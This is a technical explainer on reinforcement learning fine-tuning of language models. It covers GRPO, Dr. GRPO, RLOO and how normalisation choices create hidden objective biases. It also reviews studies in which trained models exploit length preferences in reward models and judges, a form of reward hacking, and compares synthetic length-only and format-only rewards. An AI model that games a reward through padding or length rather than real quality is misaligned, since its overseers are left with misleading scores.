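# Finding Hidden Objectives in Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning of Language Models: Ablations and Synthetic Rewards

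## How a training run can pursue more than its reward

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning usually comes after a large language model has learned from a large body of text. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, a judge scores the answers, and an update rule adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, reduce the many published algorithms to the same four steps: sample prompts, have the model generate several responses to each, label the responses as good or bad, and fine-tune on the result.

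The judge can be a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. It can also be a program that compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests. Researchers call this second method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and it is a standard way to train models to reason about mathematics and code.

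The *stated reward* is the score that the designers say they are raising. In the simplest case, it is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The update rule also contains averages, scaling factors and limits, which engineers added to keep training stable or reduce the computation it needs. Some of these push the model in directions that the stated reward does not favour, such as towards longer wrong answers. An *implicit objective bias* is a systematic push that comes from the update rule rather than the stated reward. Building up the update rule from its simplest form shows how such a bias can arise.

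### From a score to a gradient

Write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The goal is to raise the expected reward,

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\Big].$$

Nobody can sum over every possible response, so the gradient has to come from samples. The identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ makes this possible:

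$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big].$$

This is the *policy gradient* ("policy" is the field's term for the model as a source of random choices). REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, simply samples a response, finds the direction in parameter space that makes this response more likely, and steps in that direction in proportion to the reward.

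A language model writes a response one token, or word fragment, at a time. The log-probability of the response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so every token gets the same multiplier in the update. If a correct solution contains a decisive algebraic step and forty words of filler, the update reinforces both. Over many samples, the effect on the filler should average out, provided that filler is no more common in right answers than in wrong ones and that nothing else in the update rule treats it unequally.

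### Why a baseline is harmless, and when

REINFORCE is noisy. With rewards of 0 and 1 it pushes up whatever correct responses happen to turn up and learns nothing from the wrong ones. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline $b(x)$ from the reward, so that better-than-usual responses go up and worse-than-usual ones go down. On average this changes nothing:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[b(x)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=b(x)\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b(x)\,\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b(x)\,\nabla 1=0.$$

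The probabilities of all responses add up to one, so an equal push on every response cancels out. The proof requires $b$ to be independent of the sampled response and the push to be equal. If a later step multiplies each response's term by a number that depends on the response, the second expression no longer reduces to $\nabla 1$, and the baseline influences what the model learns. This causes much of the trouble with group-based methods.

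The difference between reward and baseline is the *advantage*; its sign decides whether a response becomes more or less likely. A good baseline is the expected reward for the prompt, which under 0/1 scoring is the *pass rate* $p$, the probability that the current model answers that prompt correctly. Older methods train a second network to estimate it. A cheaper way is to sample a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and let them serve as each other's baseline. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, brought one such estimator, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), to language-model training:

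$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}}=r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j.$$

Because the other responses are independent of response $i$, the proof above applies and the estimate is unbiased. If one uses the plain group mean instead, the baseline includes response $i$'s own reward. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026) show in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* that the expected gradient is then multiplied by $(G-1)/G$. This statistical bias is benign because the factor is the same for every prompt and response, so a slightly larger learning rate undoes it.

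### The GRPO objective

Sampling long answers is expensive, and it is tempting to take several gradient steps on the same batch. After the first step, however, the responses come from a model that no longer quite exists. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, deals with this in two moves. It weights each token by a *probability ratio*, the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the response was sampled,

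$$\rho_{i,t}(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})},$$

and it *clips* the ratio to a band from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon=0.2$ as a typical value. The term for one token is

$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big).$$

Suppose a token had probability 0.50 at sampling time and belongs to a response with a positive advantage. Once its probability reaches 0.60, further increases add nothing to the objective and the gradient for that token is zero. If the advantage is negative, further decreases add nothing once the probability falls to 0.40. Because the objective takes a minimum, clipping ignores a change only where it would increase the objective. A token from a response with a positive advantage whose probability has fallen to 0.35 therefore still gets its full gradient,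 which pushes the probability back up.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps PPO's ratio and clipping and takes the baseline from a group of responses. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced it, and it spread widely after the release of DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025. In the notation used here the objective is

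$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat A_i\big)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}\Big\}\right],$$

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation.

The formula has three parts besides the ratio, the clipping and the group mean. *Standard-deviation division* divides the advantages in each group by the standard deviation of that group's rewards. *Length division* is the factor $1/|y_i|$, which turns the sum over a response's tokens into an average. The third part is an optional penalty, with strength $\beta$, on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model.

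The original run used 64 responses per question and $\beta=0.04$, and it raised accuracy on the MATH benchmark of competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. It made only one update per batch of responses, so the ratios all equaled one when the gradient was computed and clipping had no effect. Clipping may do little even with repeated updates. Ahmadian and colleagues found that it was active less than 5% of the time in their PPO runs on human preferences, and that switching it off made no meaningful difference. In the simulated robotics tasks for which Schulman and colleagues designed the method, removing clipping severely hurt performance. Unlike a robot controller with random initial weights, a language model is already competent when fine-tuning starts, and it changes slowly.

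RLVR runs now mostly omit the KL penalty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the penalty kept a model close to the kind of text on which a learned reward model was reliable, and that a program that checks answers does not have this limitation.

Take one prompt and four responses, two right and two wrong.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
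|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward minus group mean | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| RLOO advantage | +0.67 | +0.67 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| GRPO advantage | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The group mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so GRPO's advantages are ±1. (Dividing by $G-1$ instead of $G$ in the variance formula gives a standard deviation of 0.577 and advantages of ±0.87.) The values in the second row are three quarters of those in the third because they differ by a factor of $(G-1)/G$. If all four responses had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the prompt. *F-GRPO* (2026) treats this property as central to group-relative methods.

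### Stated reward and effective objective

Textbooks present the choice of advantage as a matter of reducing noise. Davis and Recht show that it does more. With 0/1 rewards and a broad class of weights $Z_i$ in the place of the advantage, the average update for a prompt satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1G\sum_i Z_i\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\Big]=\nabla_\theta\,h\big(p_\theta(x)\big),$$

where $p_\theta(x)$ is the pass rate and $h$ is some function that the weights determine. The quantity on the right, averaged over prompts, is the *effective objective*: the quantity whose gradient the update rule follows on average. Plain REINFORCE gives $h(p)=p$, and then the effective objective and the expected stated reward coincide.

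They can easily come apart. A popular alternative is to throw away the wrong answers and average the gradient over the right ones, which looks like an innocent simplification. Its effective objective is close to $\log p$. On a logarithmic scale, taking a prompt from a pass rate of 1% to 2% is worth as much as taking another from 50% to 100%, while the stated reward values the second gain fifty times as highly. No one wrote that preference into the score. (An update rule need not have an effective objective at all, because a field of update directions is not always the gradient of something. One can then still ask which way it pushes.)

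Davis and Recht are not very concerned about the difference, because every increasing $h$ has the same maximum, a model that always answers correctly. They compare arguing over which algorithm is best to arguing over whether one standard loss for classifiers beats another. They are right for a model flexible enough to reach that maximum. Real runs stop well short of it, with some prompts solved and others not, so the choice of $h$ determines which prompts the training effort goes to. Their analysis also doesn't include length division, and no function $h$ of the pass rate can describe a preference for longer wrong answers.

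A more general formula covers both kinds of distortion. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, write ten recent methods as special cases of

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\alpha_{i,t}\,\min\big(s_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(s_{i,t},1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},1+\varepsilon_{\text{up}})A_i\big)-\beta R(\theta)\right],$$

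where $A_i$ is now only the reward minus the group mean, $s_{i,t}$ is some version of the probability ratio, and $R$ is the penalty term. Everything else sits in the weight $\alpha_{i,t}$. For GRPO it is $1/(G\,|y_i|\,\sigma)$, with $\sigma$ the group's standard deviation. For Dr. GRPO, the corrected variant that Liu and colleagues proposed, it is simply $1/G$. Written this way, the methods differ mostly in how loudly each response counts, and the stated reward has no say in that.

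Fontana and colleagues use the formula to show how unequal weights affect opening words that several responses share. Suppose all four responses in the table begin with the same phrase, and the two right ones are 100 tokens long and the two wrong ones 200. Because the phrase occurs equally in right and wrong answers, training should not change its probability, and under equal weights the four advantages cancel. Under GRPO's weights the sum is $\tfrac{1}{400}+\tfrac{1}{400}-\tfrac{1}{800}-\tfrac{1}{800}=\tfrac{1}{400}$, so the phrase becomes more likely. This effect is derived rather than measured, and it may often be small, because a phrase that nearly every response shares already has a probability near one, where the gradient of its log-probability is almost zero.

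The optimizer, the routine that turns gradients into parameter changes, also affects what a run learns. The usual choice, AdamW, divides a running average of past gradients by a running estimate of their size. Fontana and colleagues show that, without a KL penalty, multiplying all rewards by ten therefore leaves the update practically unchanged. For the same reason, a factor common to the whole run, such as $(G-1)/G$, has almost no effect, but one that differs between prompts or responses can still change the update. They also show that the parameters keep moving in the same direction after clipping sets the gradient to zero, because the running average still includes earlier gradients. At typical settings, the first step after clipping is still about 92% as large as the one before it, and the fifth is about two thirds as large. This continued movement matters only when a run makes several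 updates on one batch.

### Why the loss curve does not help

In most of machine learning, people look for problems in the loss, the number that training minimizes. Here the loss is the objective with its sign reversed, and it carries almost no information about progress. Fontana and colleagues explain why in their paper's appendix, beginning with the first update on a fresh batch, when every ratio equals one.

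With length division, each response contributes its advantage to the loss regardless of its length, and the advantages in a group add up to zero. For the group in the table, the sum is $1+1-1-1=0$, and it would also be zero with one or three right answers out of four. The model still learns because the slope is not zero, but this part of the loss returns to zero with each new batch. The rest of the loss is the KL penalty, if there is one. That penalty tends to grow as the model moves away from its reference, so the loss can rise during a healthy run.

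Without length division, as in Dr. GRPO, the value is proportional to $\sum_i A_i|y_i|$. For two right answers of 100 tokens each and two wrong answers of 200, with advantages of $0.5$ and $-0.5$, the sum is $0.5\times(100+100-200-200)=-100$. If the wrong answers shrink to 100 tokens, the sum rises to zero even though accuracy hasn't changed. The curve therefore tracks whether right answers are longer than wrong ones. With more complex weights, the value becomes the covariance between advantage and total weight, which depends as much on the weighting scheme as on the model. On later updates within a batch, the ratios drift away from one, and their fluctuations also affect the value.

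Before GRPO, OpenAI's *Part 3*, the policy-optimization chapter of its course Spinning Up, warned newcomers that a policy-gradient loss has the right gradient at the current parameters but no other connection to performance, and that they should watch average reward instead. Average reward is a better guide, but it cannot reveal an implicit objective bias either, because a model can become more accurate and pick up an unrelated habit in the same run.

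### Where an unexpected result can come from

A training run can end with higher benchmark scores and much longer answers, as happened with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the experimental model that made this kind of training famous. Many readers took the growing length as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. There are four places to look for an explanation.

The *reward* may make responses longer during training, either because longer reasoning produces more correct answers or because a learned judge gives longer responses higher scores. The *update rule* may also make them longer, since dividing by response length weakens the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer.

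A behaviour that seems to emerge during training may have been present in the *starting model*, because training can only reinforce what the model already produces occasionally. Liu and colleagues gave 500 competition problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained, and found that it wrote "Aha" and "wait" and went back over its steps before any reinforcement learning.

Finally, the *evaluation* can change a model's score without any training. The same researchers tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the 500-problem benchmark MATH500 with different templates, the fixed text that surrounds a question. The model scored 0.0% with the template from the R1 work, 50.6% with Qwen's own template, and 69.0% with no template. Its parameters were identical each time. If a training run started from the first template and finished at 65%,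 reinforcement learning would appear to have produced a large gain, even though the untrained model scores higher with no template.

A single before-and-after comparison cannot separate these explanations, but researchers have developed diagnostics that partly separate them. Comparison within length groups tests whether reward rose among responses of similar length, or only because the model moved towards lengths that score better. Gradient splitting measures how much of an update comes from short and long responses, or from easy and hard prompts. A third diagnostic is deriving the average update mathematically, as Davis and Recht do, to find the effective objective and compare it with the stated reward.

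The fourth method is to train on a synthetic reward whose content the experimenter knows completely, such as the same score for every response, a coin flip, or a score for length alone. A coin flip carries no information about correctness, so if accuracy still rises, as it did in some runs on Qwen2.5-Math, the cause must be the update rule, the starting model, the evaluation, or chance.

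## Length groups and a length-only reward in training from human feedback

By 2023 researchers knew that reinforcement learning from human feedback made models write longer answers, and most dismissed this as a quirk of PPO. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked in *A Long Way to Go* how much of the improvement from this training would remain without the extra length.

A learned reward model is a network trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt to give the preferred answer a higher score. Reinforcement learning then uses this score as the stated reward. The score also reflects any accidental patterns the network learned from the pairs, such as giving longer answers higher scores.

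The study used three preference datasets. WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to open questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical forum Stack Exchange, ranked by upvotes. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies with synthetic preferences. Its makers produced these by, for example, instructing a model to be unhelpful when it wrote the worse reply. For each dataset, the researchers trained a reward model and then ran PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that had already learned to follow instructions.

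### Reward gain at equal length

The analysis starts with answers to held-out prompts from the model before and after PPO. The researchers sorted all the answers into groups 20 tokens wide. Within each group $b$ they subtracted the mean reward before training, $\bar r_b^{\,0}$, from the mean reward after it, $\bar r_b^{\,1}$. They then averaged these differences, weighting each group by the number of answers it held from both models together:

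$$\text{within-group gain}=\sum_b\frac{n_b^{0}+n_b^{1}}{N}\,\big(\bar r_b^{\,1}-\bar r_b^{\,0}\big).$$

Dividing by the total gain gives the share of the gain that remains at equal length. An invented example with two groups shows how small that share can be.

| Invented example | Answers before | Mean reward before | Answers after | Mean reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 80 | 0.20 | 20 | 0.22 |
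| Long answers | 20 | 1.00 | 80 | 1.02 |
| All answers | 100 | 0.36 | 100 | 0.86 |

The mean reward rises by 0.50, but within each length group it rises by only 0.02, which is 4% of the total gain. Nearly all the gain comes from 60 answers moving into the group that already scored well.

The real results for WebGPT looked much like this. (The shares differ slightly from the ratio of the printed gains because of rounding.)

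| Dataset | Mean tokens, before and after | Total gain | Within-group gain | Share | Share with a stronger KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% | 56.5% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% | 19.1% |

Stack is the exception. Singhal and colleagues suggest this is because the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit, which left little reward to gain by writing more.

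On WebGPT and Stack, the answers from before and after training hardly overlapped in length, so few length groups had enough of both to compare. The last column shows the results when the researchers repeated the runs with three times the KL penalty, which holds the model closer to its starting point. On WebGPT, the mean length rose only to 120 tokens, but the total gain also shrank to 0.20, of which 0.03 remained within length groups.

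### Training on length alone

The second experiment replaced the reward model with a formula that takes no account of what an answer says:

$$R(y)=1-\left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L}-1\right|.$$

The score peaks when the answer reaches the target length $L$, which the researchers set at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. They kept PPO and its KL penalty. They compared results using AlpacaFarm, a panel of twelve simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models. The annotators chose between each model's answers and those of the starting model.

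| Win rate against the starting model (mean tokens) | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| The same without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

A reward model trained on thousands of human judgements did two points better than a token counter on WebGPT and one point worse on the other two datasets.

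The simulated annotators may favor longer answers, but that cannot fully explain the results of the length-only runs. Automatic judges of this kind do have that tendency. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) studied a benchmark in which a version of GPT-4 compares answers with those of a baseline model. The baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when they told it to be concise and 64.3% when they told it to be detailed. On WebGPT, however, the length-trained model averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while picking the longest of eight answers gave 141 tokens and won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty explains the difference. Repetitive padding would take the model far from its starting point, which the penalty discourages, so the model may have had to lengthen its answers with description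 instead.

The length reward was therefore enough to produce most of the measured improvement. This doesn't show that ordinary PPO used only length. On WebGPT, the two runs reached nearly the same win rate with answers of 230 and 118 tokens, so they almost certainly changed the model in different ways. On Stack, about half the reward gain remained when comparing answers of equal length.

Further experiments traced the growth in length to the reward models. The longer answer was the preferred one in only 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. Yet when the reward models scored eight answers to the same prompt, their scores correlated with length at an average of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively. The reward models had amplified a mild imbalance in the data, apparently because length was one of the few easy patterns to learn from noisy examples. Changes to PPO,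 such as discarding long answers or subtracting a length penalty, made the answers shorter, but every run that still learned ended with longer answers than it started with.

Changing the preference data could do more. After the researchers balanced the Stack pairs by length, training *shortened* answers to 148 tokens, and the simulated annotators preferred them to ordinary PPO's in 57% of comparisons. The same remedy failed elsewhere: the RLCD reward still had a correlation of 0.62 with length, and the WebGPT reward model fell to 52.6% accuracy, barely better than guessing. A reward model for harmlessness provided a useful control. Its scores fell slightly with length, and PPO on those scores did not lengthen answers. (GRPO's length division is a separate cause of longer answers.)

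*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) shows the same failure in a reward with only eight named components, one of them length. The fitted weights on length were positive, and when the researchers froze this reward and trained on it, mean length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens. When they refitted the reward during training to distinguish the model's latest answers from the demonstrations, mean length rose only from 553 to 648 tokens, and an automatic judge preferred the resulting model to the frozen-reward one in 84.2% of comparisons. Length did not grow this sharply under a frozen reward in a run from a different starting model, so a positive weight on length makes such growth possible but does not guarantee it.

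### Format and length as rewards in mathematics

With verifiable rewards, length might seem a poor substitute for correctness, but Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained models on mathematics without using any correct answers and came close to ordinary GRPO. Their format reward is 1 if the response puts a valid mathematical expression in the box for the final answer, and 0 otherwise. A second version adds a length reward. With $x$ for the response's length as a fraction of the maximum and $p=0.5$,

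$$R_{\text{length}}=\begin{cases}1-\left(1-\dfrac{x}{p}\right)^2 & x\le p,\\[2mm] 1-2\left(\dfrac{x-p}{1-p}\right)^2 & x>p.\end{cases}$$

This reward rises from 0 to 1 at half the maximum length, then drops to −1 at the limit. A response with a bad format cannot get a total score above zero.

The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks after training on one set of problems. The last column, calculated from these averages, is the gain from format and length as a share of the gain from correctness.

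| Starting model | Before | Correctness | Format only | Format and length | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 | 103% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 | 123% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (OctoThinker) | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 105% |
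| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 | 88% |

Xin and colleagues report ratios of final scores, from 92% to 107%, but these scores include what the model could already do before training with the new reward. Ratios of the gains in score vary more. The 7B model's lead over correctness training is also fragile, because more than half of it comes from solving two extra problems on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems.

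Much of the improvement seems to come from formatting answers properly. The format-only run matched the correctness run for the first 15 steps, which accounted for about 85% of the total gain, and then stopped improving. On MATH500, with moderately random sampling, the format reward raised the 7B model's rate of well-formed answers from 87.3% to 96.3% and its accuracy by almost as many points, from 61.7% to 70.1%.

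The effect of the length reward is harder to isolate because no run used it without the format reward. Adding it to the format reward raised scores by 5.3 points for the Llama model and 0.1 for the largest Qwen model. The shape of the length reward also mattered. When the researchers combined a correctness reward with a bonus that grew steadily with length, 52.9% of responses were reaching the length limit by step 54, and accuracy suffered.

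These runs also show that a substitute reward can produce similar results to the real one without explaining how the real one works. The two rewards led to similar accuracy but had opposite effects on the length of the 7B model's responses. Responses became shorter under the correctness reward, while under the format and length reward they shrank at first and then grew by 14.0% on average.

*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) found less benefit from rewarding format. With greedy decoding, where the model always takes its most probable next token, training on correctness raised accuracy from 67.3% to 78.7%, while training on format alone lowered it to 63.7%. But averaged over eight random samples per problem, the format reward raised accuracy from 42.5% to 60.3%. Each control was a single run, so the small greedy loss may be noise. The gain under sampling is much larger, and the contrast suggests that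 the format reward made the model's random samples more reliable without improving its greedy answer. Xin and colleagues saw gains under greedy decoding as well, perhaps because their starting models were still losing marks for format in that setting.

### Holding fixed what training has changed

Grouping data can expose a false explanation. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.758 between response length and a score computed from parts of a language model. That figure covers all the data, which came from experimental arms with different prompts and mean response lengths that differed by a factor of about 38. Within the arm that served as the test, the correlation was −0.025. The experimenters chose the arms before the model wrote anything, whereas response length is changed by training. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) warns that comparing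 treated and untreated cases at equal values of a variable that the treatment changes has no causal meaning in general.

The problem is that a length group can contain different prompts before and after training. In this invented example, the judge ignores length, and training improves every answer by one point.

| Invented example | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | short, reward 0 | short, reward 1 |
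| Prompt B | short, reward 2 | long, reward 3 |
| Prompt C | long, reward 4 | long, reward 5 |

The overall mean rises from 2 to 3. B has moved from the short group to the long group, so the short group still averages 1 and the long group still averages 4. The within-group gain is zero, and the analysis would attribute the whole improvement to length, which had no influence on any score. With other numbers, the analysis can attribute too little to length.

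A change in the mix of prompts probably doesn't explain the 2023 finding for WebGPT, because the correlation of 0.72 came from comparing answers to the *same* prompt. But the correlation doesn't show what the longer answers contained. If training adds a useful explanation that takes 60 tokens, comparing at equal length discards a real improvement. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls this over-control bias, where holding fixed a step through which the treatment works removes that part of its effect. People often do want more detail, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges. A within-group share of 2% therefore means that little of the gain appeared at equal length, but the other 98% may still include real improvements.

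Regression has similar limits. Dubois and colleagues fit a model that predicts the judge's choice from the competing model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, and then set the length term to zero. This narrowed the range of win rates between concise and detailed answers from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%, and the corrected ranking agreed better with human votes. But if the lengths of two models' answers barely overlap, the correction depends on extrapolation, a problem that *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises for this benchmark.

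An alternative is to change the length of the answers directly. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) used a language model to make each answer longer or shorter, aiming to change nothing else. Rewriting also fixes typos and tidies the prose, so they rewrote each result back to its original length and compared the two rewrites, which had both been tidied. Across several leading reward models, the effect of length was much smaller than a plain comparison of long and short answers suggested. The method measures how a reward model responds to length, but it doesn't show what training on that reward would do.

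One can also keep the average length from changing during training. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a learned reward with ordinary GRPO, and the model's average answer on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A variant that rescales rewards by length raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with answers averaging 1,178 tokens. Growth in average length cannot explain that gain, though individual answers may still have become longer or shorter.

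## The length division in GRPO

A learned reward model can favour long answers, as the WebGPT runs showed, but a program that checks the final answer gives the same score to a 100-token response and a 400-token response that reach the same answer. Responses still grew longer in DeepSeek-R1-Zero and in several attempts to reproduce it. In March 2025, Liu and colleagues argued that part of this growth comes from GRPO's length division.

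### What the division favours

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage and then divides by the response's length. If half the answers in a group are right, the advantages are +1 and −1, and the tokens get the following weights. (The table leaves out the factor $1/G$, which is the same for every response.)

| Answer | Advantage | Weight on each token |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.01 |
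| Right, 400 tokens | +1 | +0.0025 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.01 |
| Wrong, 400 tokens | −1 | −0.0025 |

Because all tokens in a response share one weight, that weight multiplies the gradient of the whole response's log-probability. Apart from factors that all responses to a prompt have in common, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\frac{r(x,y)-p}{|y|}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

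This is the ordinary policy gradient with $(r-p)/|y|$ in place of the reward. The stated reward is the same for all right answers and the same for all wrong answers. The new score is higher for shorter right answers. It is also higher for longer wrong answers, because a wrong answer scores $-p/|y|$, which approaches zero as the answer gets longer.

One can separate the push on accuracy from the push on length. Let $u_+$ be the average of $1/|y|$ among right answers to the prompt and $u_-$ the average among wrong ones. The expected value of $r/|y|$ is then $p\,u_+$, the expected value of $1/|y|$ is $p\,u_++(1-p)\,u_-$, and the product rule turns the average update into

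$$\big[(1-p)\,u_++p\,u_-\big]\nabla p\;+\;p(1-p)\,\big(\nabla u_+-\nabla u_-\big).$$

The part with $\nabla p$ raises the pass rate, as the stated reward is meant to. The rest raises $u_+$, which makes right answers shorter, and lowers $u_-$, which makes wrong answers longer. This effect on length disappears when the model always or never solves a prompt, because $p(1-p)$ is then zero. In general, the sum of the two parts isn't the gradient of any function, so GRPO with length division has no exact effective objective.

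The pushes on right and wrong answers have the same coefficient at every pass rate. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly argues that the bias matters little in GRPO because right and wrong responses contribute about equally to each step. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a related method that uses one probability ratio for a whole response and clips whole responses at once. Even with equal coefficients, the effects in GRPO may not cancel, because training may lengthen a model's wrong answers more easily than it shortens the right ones.

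Dividing by length also affects features that right and wrong answers share. Suppose a right answer of 100 tokens and a wrong answer of 400 begin with the same words. By the shared-opening result of Fontana and colleagues, each shared token receives $0.01-0.0025=+0.0075$ instead of zero. If the wrong answer were the shorter of the two, the sign would flip and the opening would become less likely.

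Over many groups, a push that every opening receives equally has no effect, for the same reason that a baseline is harmless, but openings that receive different pushes compete. Suppose a second opening leads to right answers just as often but first restates the question in 50 tokens. The two answers are now 150 and 450 tokens long, and the net weight on the opening is $\tfrac{1}{150}-\tfrac{1}{450}\approx 0.0044$. Both openings earn the same average stated reward, but the length division gives a larger push to the one without the restatement.

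When wrong answers are longer than right ones, the length division discourages padding that both share. The only extra length it encourages is specific to wrong answers, such as another round of attempts after the first has failed. The average length of all responses mixes these effects, so a good experiment has to track right and wrong answers separately.

### Dr. GRPO against GRPO

Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right") drops both the length division and the standard-deviation division. To drop the first, the code divides each response's summed loss by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of by the response's own length. The choice of constant only rescales the gradient. The result is the RLOO estimator up to a constant factor, so the average update again follows the gradient of the expected stated reward.

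Liu and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO on questions from the MATH dataset. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty. Responses grew longer under both methods while the reward rose, but once it began to level off, they kept growing only under GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, wrong answers were substantially shorter after training with Dr. GRPO than after training with GRPO, without a notable drop in accuracy.

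A second comparison used Llama-3.2-3B. The plain model gained little from reinforcement learning, but a version first given further pretraining on mathematical text gained much more. With GRPO, the Llama model's accuracy and response length rose together, as they had in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Dr. GRPO prevented much of the increase in length. The researchers also found that more frequent reflection in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers did not necessarily go with higher accuracy.

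The problem is older than GRPO. PPO's objective, as Liu and colleagues write it, sums over tokens without dividing by the response's length, but they found the division in the PPO code of all five open projects they inspected (TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero). They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where text fills a context of fixed length and the divisor is therefore constant. SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero were among the early reproductions of R1-Zero, so the division may also explain the length growth in those PPO runs.

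The comparison's one serious weakness is that Dr. GRPO removes two terms at once. Standard-deviation division mainly changes how much each prompt counts, but it can also affect length, as an experiment on number puzzles below shows. The Qwen and Llama runs therefore show that the two divisions together lengthen wrong answers, but not how much each contributes.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model with about one billion parameters for 80 steps on grade-school mathematics problems, with two random seeds. One variant replaced only the length division with a constant, and another also removed the standard-deviation division, which makes it Dr. GRPO. Only Dr. GRPO beat the standard run's accuracy of 52.6% with both seeds, but its two scores, 52.9% and 54.4%, differ from each other about as much as they differ from the standard run's. This comparison covers only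 accuracy, so it doesn't answer the question about length.

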